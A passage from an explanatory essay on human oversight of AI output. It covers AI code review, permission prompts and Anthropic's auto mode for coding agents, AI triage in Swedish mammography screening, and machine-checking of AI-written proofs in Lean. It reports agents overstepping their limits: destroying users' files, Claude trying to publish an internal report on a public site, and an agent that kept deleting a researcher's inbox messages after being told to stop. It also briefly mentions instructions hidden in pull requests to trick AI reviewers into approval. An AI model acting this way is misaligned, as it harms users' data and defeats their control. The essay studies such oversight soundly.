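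If the AI catches 80% of bugs (a) and a person catches 40% of the rest (h), the person catches another 8% of all bugs. Both figures are invented. If a rises to 95% and h stays the same, the person adds only 2%. Monperrus is right that the benefit per change shrinks. The total benefit shrinks less if the company merges three times as many changes, and a few of the remaining bugs may be very expensive. A company needs estimates of both a and h before it can say that human review costs more than it saves.

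*The End of Code Review* offers little evidence about either number. Monperrus relies heavily on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, of which the best agents solve over 80%. These tasks test whether an agent can fix a problem it has been given, but a reviewer has to notice problems nobody has mentioned. He also cites studies in which AI programs wrote review comments about as good as those of trained people on part of a test set, but the quality of those comments doesn't show how many bugs the programs missed.

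Programmers disagree about AI reviewers as well. Agarwal and colleagues used language models to help analyse a sample of 3,100 articles and online discussions about code review. One source claimed that a product called CodeRabbit catches about 82% of planted bugs, with a false-positive rate of 15%. Others complained that AI reviewers find style problems but miss faults that appear only under heavy load, or that they flag safe code. The researchers did not test these opinions and sales claims. They also cite a study in which AI reviewers' comments on agent-written code were mostly about style. Researchers are only beginning to evaluate the automated reviewers that now do much of this work, according to He and colleagues.

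Monperrus himself acknowledges that a model reviewing code may miss the same kinds of bug it introduces when writing code. He suggests requiring agreement among several agents built on different models, but extra reviewers help only if their mistakes differ. He also warns that an attacker could hide instructions in a proposed change that lead the AI reviewer to approve it. He concedes that no complete defence exists, which is a serious problem for open-source projects that accept code from strangers.

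Bodkin and colleagues object that companies have no proof that AI review is adequate, and that it cannot replace people who understand the system until such proof exists. Monperrus answers that agents can explain each change on demand, though he admits that teams may lose the informal conversations through which they share knowledge. Some programmers in the sources that Agarwal and colleagues analysed call the resulting loss of understanding "comprehension debt". A team that has not read its own code has more trouble repairing it later and judging the next change. An agent's explanation helps only if somebody takes the time to read it and can tell whether it is right.

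Companies can also add an AI reviewer and leave the decision to people. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, compared 689 open-source maintainers who began to use GitHub's Copilot Reviewer with others who had not yet adopted it. After adoption, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more review comments on each. Pull requests from people merged slightly faster, but those from automated accounts, mostly simple rule-based programs, merged more slowly.

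The AI reviewer therefore did not reduce the maintainers' workload overall. Xu and colleagues suggest that quick, predictable feedback encourages people to submit more. The increase in human submissions lasted only about a month, and they eventually fell below the comparison group's. Submissions from automated accounts kept rising. The study measured workload and speed, so it does not show whether projects with an AI reviewer caught more bugs.

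He and colleagues also accept that people will not read every change. They recommend that companies decide in advance which pull requests may skip human review, set targets for review coverage and depth as well as output, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. Monperrus proposes something similar for risky changes, but would have people review far less code.

Many open-source projects already seem to sort changes by risk. In the data from Agarwal and colleagues, 69% of merged agent-written changes to tests had no human review, compared with 25% of bug fixes. Skipping review of tests can be risky even though customers never run them, because reviewers often treat passing tests as a reason to approve other code. If an agent misunderstands a requirement and bases both the code and its test on that misunderstanding, the test will pass.

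A company could measure how much its human reviewers add by planting 200 known bugs in realistic pull requests on a test copy of its software, then having people and the AI reviewer check them separately. Suppose the AI catches 160 bugs and the people catch 80. If the AI also caught 70 of those 80, the people add 10 bugs, or 5% of the 200. If it caught only 50 of them, the people add 30, or 15%. People would probably catch fewer bugs in everyday work, so the company should also plant some in ordinary pull requests and remove any that get through review before customers receive the software.

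## Permission prompts for coding agents

A coding agent is an AI program that carries out programming tasks largely by itself. While it works, it also acts on the developer's computer, where it may delete files, install software or send data to a website. A colleague who reviews the pull request sees only the finished code, which may not show any of these actions. Many agents therefore pause before such an action and show a permission prompt, a very small sign-off that asks the developer to allow or refuse it.

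### Why an agent asks so often

An agent breaks a task into short steps. To fix a bug, it might edit a file, run the tests, read the error message, edit the file again and rerun the tests. Claude Code originally asked for permission before every file change and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). One repair could easily produce a dozen prompts. Anthropic puts the total at dozens or hundreds of decisions a day.

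In a usage report, Anthropic found that people spend an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code, or four hours per working day. If a permission prompt came every two minutes (an invented rate), a developer would get 120 a day and spend an hour reading them at 30 seconds each. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* complained that having to click every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster".

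More reading time would not always help, because many prompts contain too little information. The usual prompt shows the raw command on a single line, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ranks among the least informative formats. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a command that runs a Python setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains, so a developer who hasn't opened the script can't judge the command.

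### What developers do with the prompts

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure had risen to 97%. The rise could mean that the agent had improved, that users had become less careful or that different people were using the program. Anthropic blames approval fatigue, the loss of attention that follows many approval requests in a row. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, also considers approval fatigue a core weakness of such prompts, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

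Independent surveys suggest that many developers read permission prompts superficially. Of the 107 practitioners who answered the permission questions for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% said they read prompts carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. However, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which could do damage.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. For individual kinds, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a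 difference that chance could explain.

Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey doesn't establish the cause, and developers who approve carelessly may have seen more go wrong. Respondents may also have overstated their care, so actual reviewing could be worse.

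Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned permission checks off or told it to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Weak user review played a part in 105 of them, and in 80 the user had approved all actions in advance. These reports don't include sessions in which automatic approval did no harm, so they can't show how risky it is.

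### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's August 2026 study measured how many dangerous commands people stop. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic also tested the same commands in auto mode, where a second AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks any it classifies as dangerous.

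People stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that people approved and allowed 6 that people stopped. By subtraction, people and auto mode both stopped 137 commands (143 − 6) and both allowed 110 (1,053 − 937 − 6).

| | People stopped it | People approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
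| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the testers or auto mode could veto a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone. The commands that auto mode missed were apparently harder for people to catch too. The testers caught only 5% of them, but 15% of those auto mode blocked. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 misses instead of 6.

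Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. A developer who caught 17% of dangerous commands in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that would catch 8% of them over a 200-prompt session, if they were spread evenly.

The decline could be a form of the low-prevalence effect rather than tiredness, since a tester who has seen 50 harmless prompts has some reason to expect another. If so, planting dangerous commands and giving reviewers feedback on them might help more than breaks, which would help tired reviewers. Anthropic does not report how many testers saw the dangerous command late, or whether the vendor chose at random when to show it. If the timing was not random, the testers who saw it late may have included more people who click quickly.

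### How well the result applies to real work

Anthropic was evaluating its own product and has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. It reports that Team and Enterprise users who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, which add to the work of the people who review finished code.

The 13.6% could be too low or too high for real projects. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, and a developer whose own database was at stake would probably read more closely. Approving a destructive command in a disposable test environment can even be reasonable, and 82.2% of the practitioners surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were obvious, which should have made detection easier than in ordinary work.

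A detection rate is also hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, because a check that blocked every command would detect every dangerous one. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rates for the August experiment. In March it reported that auto mode had wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from its employees' work, so auto mode did not achieve its detection rate by blocking almost everything.

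People did much better in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. Participants who decided on each action separately blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

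These participants saw only 18 prompts, all in plain language, and more than a third of the actions deserved a refusal. Any of these conditions could have helped them. Some of their approvals were also harmless. For example, 88% of participants allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, but only 21% let the assistant announce publicly that the user was travelling.

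Auto mode has also done somewhat worse on real cases. In March, Anthropic tested it on 52 dangerous actions that Claude Code had attempted in employees' sessions, and it missed nine (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%, so the 11% miss rate in August is not clearly an improvement.

Anthropic found the 52 cases because an employee had refused the action or because it was flagged later, so some people at work do stop dangerous actions at the prompt. If a careful developer caught a hypothetical 40% of the 17% that auto mode missed, she would raise detection by about 7 percentage points instead of half a point. That possibility supports Anthropic's advice. In March it warned that auto mode was not a substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still advised developers to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure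 themselves.

### Approving a plan instead of each step

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of plans and 3% of individual permission prompts, which suggests that they review more carefully when decisions are fewer and larger. One possible reason is that they have more time for each decision. A developer with 20 minutes a day for approvals has ten seconds for each of 120 prompts, or two minutes for each of ten plans. A plan is also easier to judge because it is in ordinary language and concerns what the developer wants done, which she knows well. Rejecting it may save an hour of wasted work, whereas refusing one command mostly causes a delay.

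But a high rejection rate for plans doesn't mean that people catch more dangers in them. The developers Wu and colleagues surveyed most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was going in the wrong direction (65%). Only 34% listed a risky or destructive command among their reasons. Reviewers can readily notice a misunderstanding in a plan, but the agent may choose a dangerous command much later, in response to an unforeseen problem. In one case inside Anthropic, a plan to upload a report to an internal drive would have deserved approval, but when the upload failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site.

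Experiments only partly support plan review. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), involving users helped fix flawed plans but could make good plans worse, and it did not reliably lead people to trust the agent only when it was right. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people relied too much on an agent when the display emphasised its overall process instead of the individual steps. A redesigned display helped 12 participants find errors faster but did not make them meaningfully more accurate.

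Reducing the number of prompts did not improve decisions in Yan's experiment either. One group received only ten prompts because a model had approved the other eight actions in advance. These participants spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, while those who judged all 18 spent 8. The model had correctly left all seven actions that went too far for participants to review, but they blocked only 53.9% of them, slightly less than the 59.6% blocked by the group that judged all 18.

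Another group set standing rules before the day began. For each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, they could choose "always allow", "never allow" or "ask me". They chose "ask me" in 114 of 140 cases, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions that came up. Yan calls this a gap between expressing a preference and committing to a rule. Standing rules can save attention only if people are willing to choose "always" or "never" for some actions.

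Developers may prefer a few checks during the work. Participants in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) disliked confirming a task only at the end, but one would rather have done the task himself than check every step. Participants accepted fewer checks when the agent was accurate. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to pause before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted a pause when instructions were ambiguous. Such pauses are a form of triage, and they work only if the agent recognises when to pause. A company could compare these pauses with plans and single prompts by planting the same dangerous action in each and counting how often people stop it.

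### Watching instead of approving

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that experienced users shift from approving actions to letting the agent work and stepping in when something needs correcting. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share exceeded 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

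The Decoder draws a less favourable conclusion in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, noting that experienced users grant much more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Both readings fit the figures, since interruptions nearly doubled but more than nine in ten turns still ran without one. Some of the increase is expected, because users who approve each step can redirect the agent whenever it asks and have less need to interrupt. People who reach 750 sessions are also unusually heavy users, and may have differed from the others from the start.

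Most of the interruptions seem to concern the quality of the work. Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%), or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Interrupting is also a poor defence against actions that take effect immediately. Yan cites a safety researcher whose agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. A permission prompt before the first deletion would have given her a chance to refuse.

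Watching an agent is also like working in the control rooms Bainbridge described, because the agent sets the pace. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, which is longer than the half-hour limit from the vigilance experiments.

People who actively check an agent's work may still miss defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected an agent's output but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, though their detection rate varied considerably. How often someone interrupts or checks an agent is therefore a weak measure of how well they oversee it.

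### Automated approval becomes the default

Anthropic introduced auto mode as an option in March 2026 and made it available to all Claude Code users in July. From 14 August it was the default for new sessions on individual and small-team plans, unless the user had already chosen another setting. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on those plans. *Choose a permission mode*, in the Claude Code documentation, now describes auto mode as the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in recent versions.

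Besides the tester study, Anthropic justified the change with data from real use in May and June. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These are shares of flagged sessions, so they do not measure the risk per session. For example, if the safety systems had flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 auto mode sessions, these rates would mean 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful auto mode sessions. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

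Auto mode is very likely an improvement for someone who had switched off all checks, but in March Anthropic itself called it "arguably a regression" for someone who read every prompt carefully. The tester study suggests that few people read that carefully, at least when they have little to lose. A developer who sees prompts only for production changes might get five a week instead of 120 a day, and could spend several minutes on each. To work this way under the new default, she has to remember to switch back to manual approval before the agent touches a production system.

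## Reading mammograms with AI triage in Sweden

In auto mode, a second AI model takes over most of a developer's approvals. Researchers at Lund University tested a more cautious use of AI in breast screening, where the system decided only whether one or two radiologists would read each X-ray. They followed the women for two years, so their results include cancers that the radiologists missed.

### Two readers for every X-ray

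European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram (a breast X-ray), because either may miss a tumour. In the Skåne region, around Malmö, the second reader can see the first one's verdict. Either reader can refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide whether to recall the woman for further tests.

Double reading takes a lot of time for each extra cancer it finds. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. That is one extra cancer for about 2,300 second readings, or 45 hours of work at the 50 readings an hour they assume. Many countries do not have enough breast radiologists to keep doing double reading.

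### How the trial worked

The MASAI trial ran in Sweden's national screening programme from April 2021 to December 2022. A computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. The program failed to score 368 examinations, which went back to ordinary double reading.

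Radiologists saw the score in their worklist before reading the case. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious spots on the image, but these marks stayed hidden until the radiologist had read the case and turned them on. The program separately flagged roughly the riskiest 1%, and radiologists had instructions to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

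At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, and the program could not recall or clear a woman. The researchers planned a safety check after 80,000 women and could have stopped the trial if the detection rate in the AI group had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the usual 5.

### Fewer readings and more cancers found

The table combines the full screening results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with the later follow-up from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancers are those that screening misses and doctors then diagnose between two screenings, or within two years of a woman's last one.

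| | AI-supported screening | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Detection rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Using AI triage, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no change in false alarms. Nobody measured the time saved, but at 50 readings an hour it would be about 970 hours.

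In their report on the safety check, when the AI group had about 40,000 women, Lång and colleagues broke down that group's results by risk score, which shows how well the program sorted the women. The last column is again based on 50 readings an hour and leaves out consensus meetings.

| Risk score | Women | Cancers found | Women per cancer | Reading time per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 (one reader) | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,100 | 102 hours |
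| 8–9 (one reader) | 6,351 | 30 | 212 | 4 hours |
| 10 (two readers) | 2,875 | 208 | 14 | 33 minutes |

The 7% of women with the highest score had 85% of the cancers that screening found. That probably overstates how well the program sorted the women, because two readers who knew the score was high examined those images, and the table leaves out cancers that everybody missed. In earlier studies of the same version, the program gave its top score to 87–90% of cancers found at screening but only 45% of interval cancers, which human readers also tended to miss.

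Triage made cancer about 12 times as common among the doubly read images as in the whole group, which is an unusually large change. In an editorial quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe calculated that removing half of all cases would at most raise prevalence from 0.4% to 0.8%. Lång and colleagues expected readers who knew the risk to look harder at high-risk images and raise fewer false alarms on low-risk ones. The low-prevalence effect suggests a drawback, because a radiologist who sees one cancer in 5,000 images may miss it.

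MASAI removed the second reader from most examinations and gave the remaining reader help from AI. The results support making these changes together, but they do not show that hospitals could drop the second reader without adding AI.

### What interval cancers reveal

Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, are a better test of reduced reading than the number of cancers found at screening. That number doesn't measure how many cancers the readers missed, and it can rise because screening finds harmless tumours. A dangerous tumour that a radiologist misses usually keeps growing. When a doctor diagnoses it, the regional cancer registry records it, so the mistake, unlike a wrong insurance denial, comes to light without an appeal.

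Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept at most 20% more interval cancers in the AI group. The AI group had 12% fewer, with a plausible range from 35% fewer to 18% more. The upper end is just inside the limit, so less reading did not lead to many more interval cancers. But ecancer's press report, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, presents the 12% as a reduction caused by AI, although chance could easily explain it.

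The detection rates also need some care. The interval rates correspond to about 82 cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other:

detection rate with AI = 338 ÷ (338 + 82) = 80.5%

detection rate with double reading = 262 ÷ (262 + 93) = 73.8%

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Even with 93 interval cancers, the AI group's detection rate would have been 78.4%, so most of the improvement comes from the extra cancers found. Some of those might have surfaced only after the two years, some might never have caused harm, and some of the difference could be chance. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade tumours still confined to the milk ducts, which makes widespread overdiagnosis less likely. But the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths, as Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis.

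An interval cancer isn't always a reader's mistake. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, re-examined 119 cases from a Swiss programme and found visible signs of cancer in only 31%. If that share held in Sweden, about 29 of the 93 interval cancers after double reading were visible on the mammogram. An 18% rise in interval cancers would mean about 17 more, and if all of those were visible, avoidable misses would rise by 58%. The best estimate is that interval cancers fell, but even a trial of 100,000 women can't rule out a 58% rise in avoidable misses.

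### What happens when the AI is wrong

A smaller experiment had much less reassuring results for radiologists working with AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. The researchers prepared a suggested rating for each mammogram, which the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

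Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. These figures don't include readings made without a suggestion, so part of the gap may come from right suggestions helping the radiologists. Choosing the wrong category does not always mean missing a cancer. Sánchez adds that the error rate was far above that of systems in clinical use and that no patient's care depended on the readings.

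A newer study, *Automation bias in action* by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, used a commercial AI product and its real mistakes. Ten British screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again with it six weeks later. According to Sánchez, the readers' median detection rate for cancers the AI had missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. With 14 such cases, that is a drop from about ten cancers to five or six.

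False alarms did not have the same effect. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that the median reader correctly cleared 39% of the healthy images that the AI wrongly marked, compared with 21% when reading without AI. The study supports the part of Dratsch and colleagues' result that matters most for safety, but not the idea that readers accept every wrong suggestion. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately chose many cases that the AI got wrong.

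Experience may protect readers more on other tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI findings strongly influenced inexperienced readers of brain scans but did not change how often very experienced readers judged a scan normal. The study had only nine readers.

### Why both results can be true

Triage changes who reads which images, and a wrong AI suggestion changes how a reader judges an image. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) looked at both effects. Radiologists read 758 old Swedish mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, first without AI and later with it.

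The original screening had detected 61% of these cancers and cleared 98% of the healthy women. Reading the cancer-rich set without AI, the study radiologists detected 81% but cleared only 67%. Radiologists seem to become more suspicious when a set contains many cancers, though they may also have been more willing to flag examinations because their decisions had no consequences for patients. With AI advice, they detected 75% and cleared 86%, which was closer to the AI's performance. They missed 39 cancers they had detected without the advice and detected 16 they had missed. They also read faster, taking 13 seconds per examination instead of 21.

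MASAI's readers saw AI output too, so they were exposed to the same danger. Whether such help does good overall depends largely on how often the AI fails. Let m be the share of cancers the AI misses, L the resulting drop in the readers' detection of those cancers, and G the gain on the cancers it flags:

change in detection = (1 − m) × G − m × L

Suppose L is 32 percentage points, as in the British study. If the AI misses 10% of cancers, a gain of 3.6 points on the other cancers is needed to break even. If it misses 30%, the gain has to be almost 14 points. An experiment with many AI errors can therefore show serious harm from the same kind of help that does good in a clinic where errors are rare.

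The Swedish radiologists also did not simply obey the program. They recalled only 38.9% of the women it flagged as extra high risk, although they were told to recall these women unless the alarm was obviously false. This is good evidence about how the radiologists handled false alarms, but weak evidence about how they handled cancers with low scores, where a single reader was the only safeguard.

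Lång and colleagues warn that proof that AI is safe could make radiologists rely too heavily on it over time. Sánchez describes an early sign of a related problem among experienced doctors who perform bowel examinations in Poland. When working without AI, they found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced AI for routine use, and in 22.4% afterward. The study compared two three-month periods, so a change in patients could also explain the drop.

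### Whether triage would work for code, decisions and text

Swedish screening was unusually well suited to AI triage. Readers answered one narrow question, a registry recorded later cancers, the software version stayed the same, and the researchers ran a trial before recommending adoption. The program also scored images it had not produced, whereas an AI model that ranks AI-written code may overlook the same errors as the model that wrote it.

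A large software company could still run a similar trial by randomly assigning low-risk changes to one human reviewer or none, then tracing every outage and security fault back to its source for a year or two. The company that doubled its output handled nearly twice as many pull requests in 28 months as there were women in MASAI. A company running the trial would have to build its own equivalent of the cancer registry, since counting reverts would miss many faults. It would also face two problems that MASAI did not. A bug merged in one group could break code in the other, and an attacker could design a harmful change to look safe.

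Software also changes faster than researchers can test it. Nearly five years passed between MASAI's first screening and the publication of its interval cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that a newer version of Transpara gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the version used in MASAI. This update was an improvement, but another might not be. Lång and colleagues plan to keep the trial's images and run new versions on them. A software company could do the same with old pull requests whose bugs it knows. Such tests would show whether the scores had become worse, but not whether the people using them had become less careful.

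Administrative decisions often involve a narrow question, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit, but officials may never learn that they answered it wrongly. A woman with a missed cancer will probably become ill and see a doctor, while a person wrongly refused a benefit may go without it. An agency could randomly assign cases to full or reduced review. It would then need independent officials to reread a sample from each group, and their verdicts would be less certain than a biopsy.

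AI-written text is the least suited to this kind of triage, because a report can be wrong in many ways and a false sentence may never lead to a recorded event that reveals the error. Checking the text can also take nearly as much thought as writing it. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for the others, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that a radiologist can check a marked spot by looking at it, but a doctor has to redo much of the reasoning to check a written diagnosis. The trial did not test this explanation, but if it is correct, triage of text would work best for narrow questions that an editor can settle quickly, such as whether a quotation appears in the cited source.

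## Checking mathematics written by AI

Mathematical proofs differ from most AI-written text because a computer can check every step if someone first writes the proof in a suitable programming language. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased AI model. They make up 372 families of related results. A family can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

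### What OpenAI published and what failed

About 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical reasoning (Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*). OpenAI acknowledged that some of the others could contain errors, and promised to fix them quickly. The company describes the manuscripts as raw research data rather than polished papers (Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026).

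Two months earlier, OpenAI had released only ten results, all with formal proofs, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). The share with a machine-checked proof fell as the volume grew, much as the share of human-reviewed code did at the company that doubled its output. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch, which tracks withdrawn research, that he thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

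Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI withdrew all three a day after release. It also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit, but Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts with spotting the error behind the withdrawals.

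These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the release, but the share with faults may be higher because not all of the others had been checked. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer add in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that repairs of this kind are normal in advanced mathematics.

Independent experts had looked at only a small part of OpenAI's AI-written mathematics. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field, and found seven notable and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* describes the results as confirmed by the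 independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group had not endorsed them.

### What Lean can and cannot check

A Lean proof starts with a precise statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from those definitions, from accepted axioms or from results already proved. The kernel checks the thousandth step as strictly as the first, unlike human reviewers, whose attention declines. A reader should confirm that the author has added no extra axioms and has not used the "sorry" keyword, which makes Lean accept unfinished proofs.

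Lean cannot determine whether the formal statement means the same as the sentence in the paper. Suppose an AI system claims to have proved Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A prime is a number above 1 whose only positive divisors are 1 and itself. The system's formal definition leaves out both "above 1" and "only", so it counts a number as prime if 1 and the number itself divide it. Every positive whole number now qualifies. The proof takes one line:

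n = 1 + (n − 1)

For example, 100 is 1 + 99, and both numbers count as "primes" under this definition. Lean would correctly accept the proof because the theorem follows from the definition, but the proof doesn't prove Goldbach's conjecture.

A reviewer could catch this mistake by testing the definition on a familiar case. Under the faulty definition, Lean would accept a proof that 9 is prime. The test takes minutes, but it catches only errors that someone thinks to test for. A less obvious error can come from subtracting natural numbers, because Lean's result never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. An author who forgets this may state a different theorem from the one intended.

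Lean also cannot establish that a result is new or important. All ten August results had formal proofs, but experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

### From 300 pages to one sentence

Mathematicians had already used formal proof to settle a case that human referees could not. In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the pyramid greengrocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74%. The American mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998. It combined roughly 300 pages of argument with long computer calculations, and the *Annals of Mathematics* asked a panel of 12 referees to check it. After about four years, the panel's leader reported that the referees were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not fully certify it and had run out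 of energy to continue. The journal still published the proof in 2005.

Hales had by then started the Flyspeck project to write the whole proof in a form that a computer could check. He and his collaborators finished in 2014, using the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle, which do the same job as Lean. Their formal statement is short enough to put in a sentence. It defines a packing as a set of points, the centres of balls of radius 1, with any two points at least 2 apart so that the balls do not overlap. For every packing there is a constant c such that, for every r of at least 1:

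number of points within distance r of the origin ≤ πr³ ÷ √18 + c × r²

A sphere of radius r has r³ times the volume of one ball, so dividing by r³ gives approximately the share of space that the balls fill. The right-hand side becomes π ÷ √18 + c ÷ r. As r grows, the second term approaches zero, leaving π ÷ √18, or about 74%.

The referees had to follow the whole argument and trust or repeat the calculations. Someone who trusts the proof assistant only has to check that this sentence and its definitions express Kepler's claim. That is much less to read, but a single wrong word can make the theorem trivially true. For example, if the definition allowed only finite packings, c could be the number of points.

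### When the paper and the Lean proof differ

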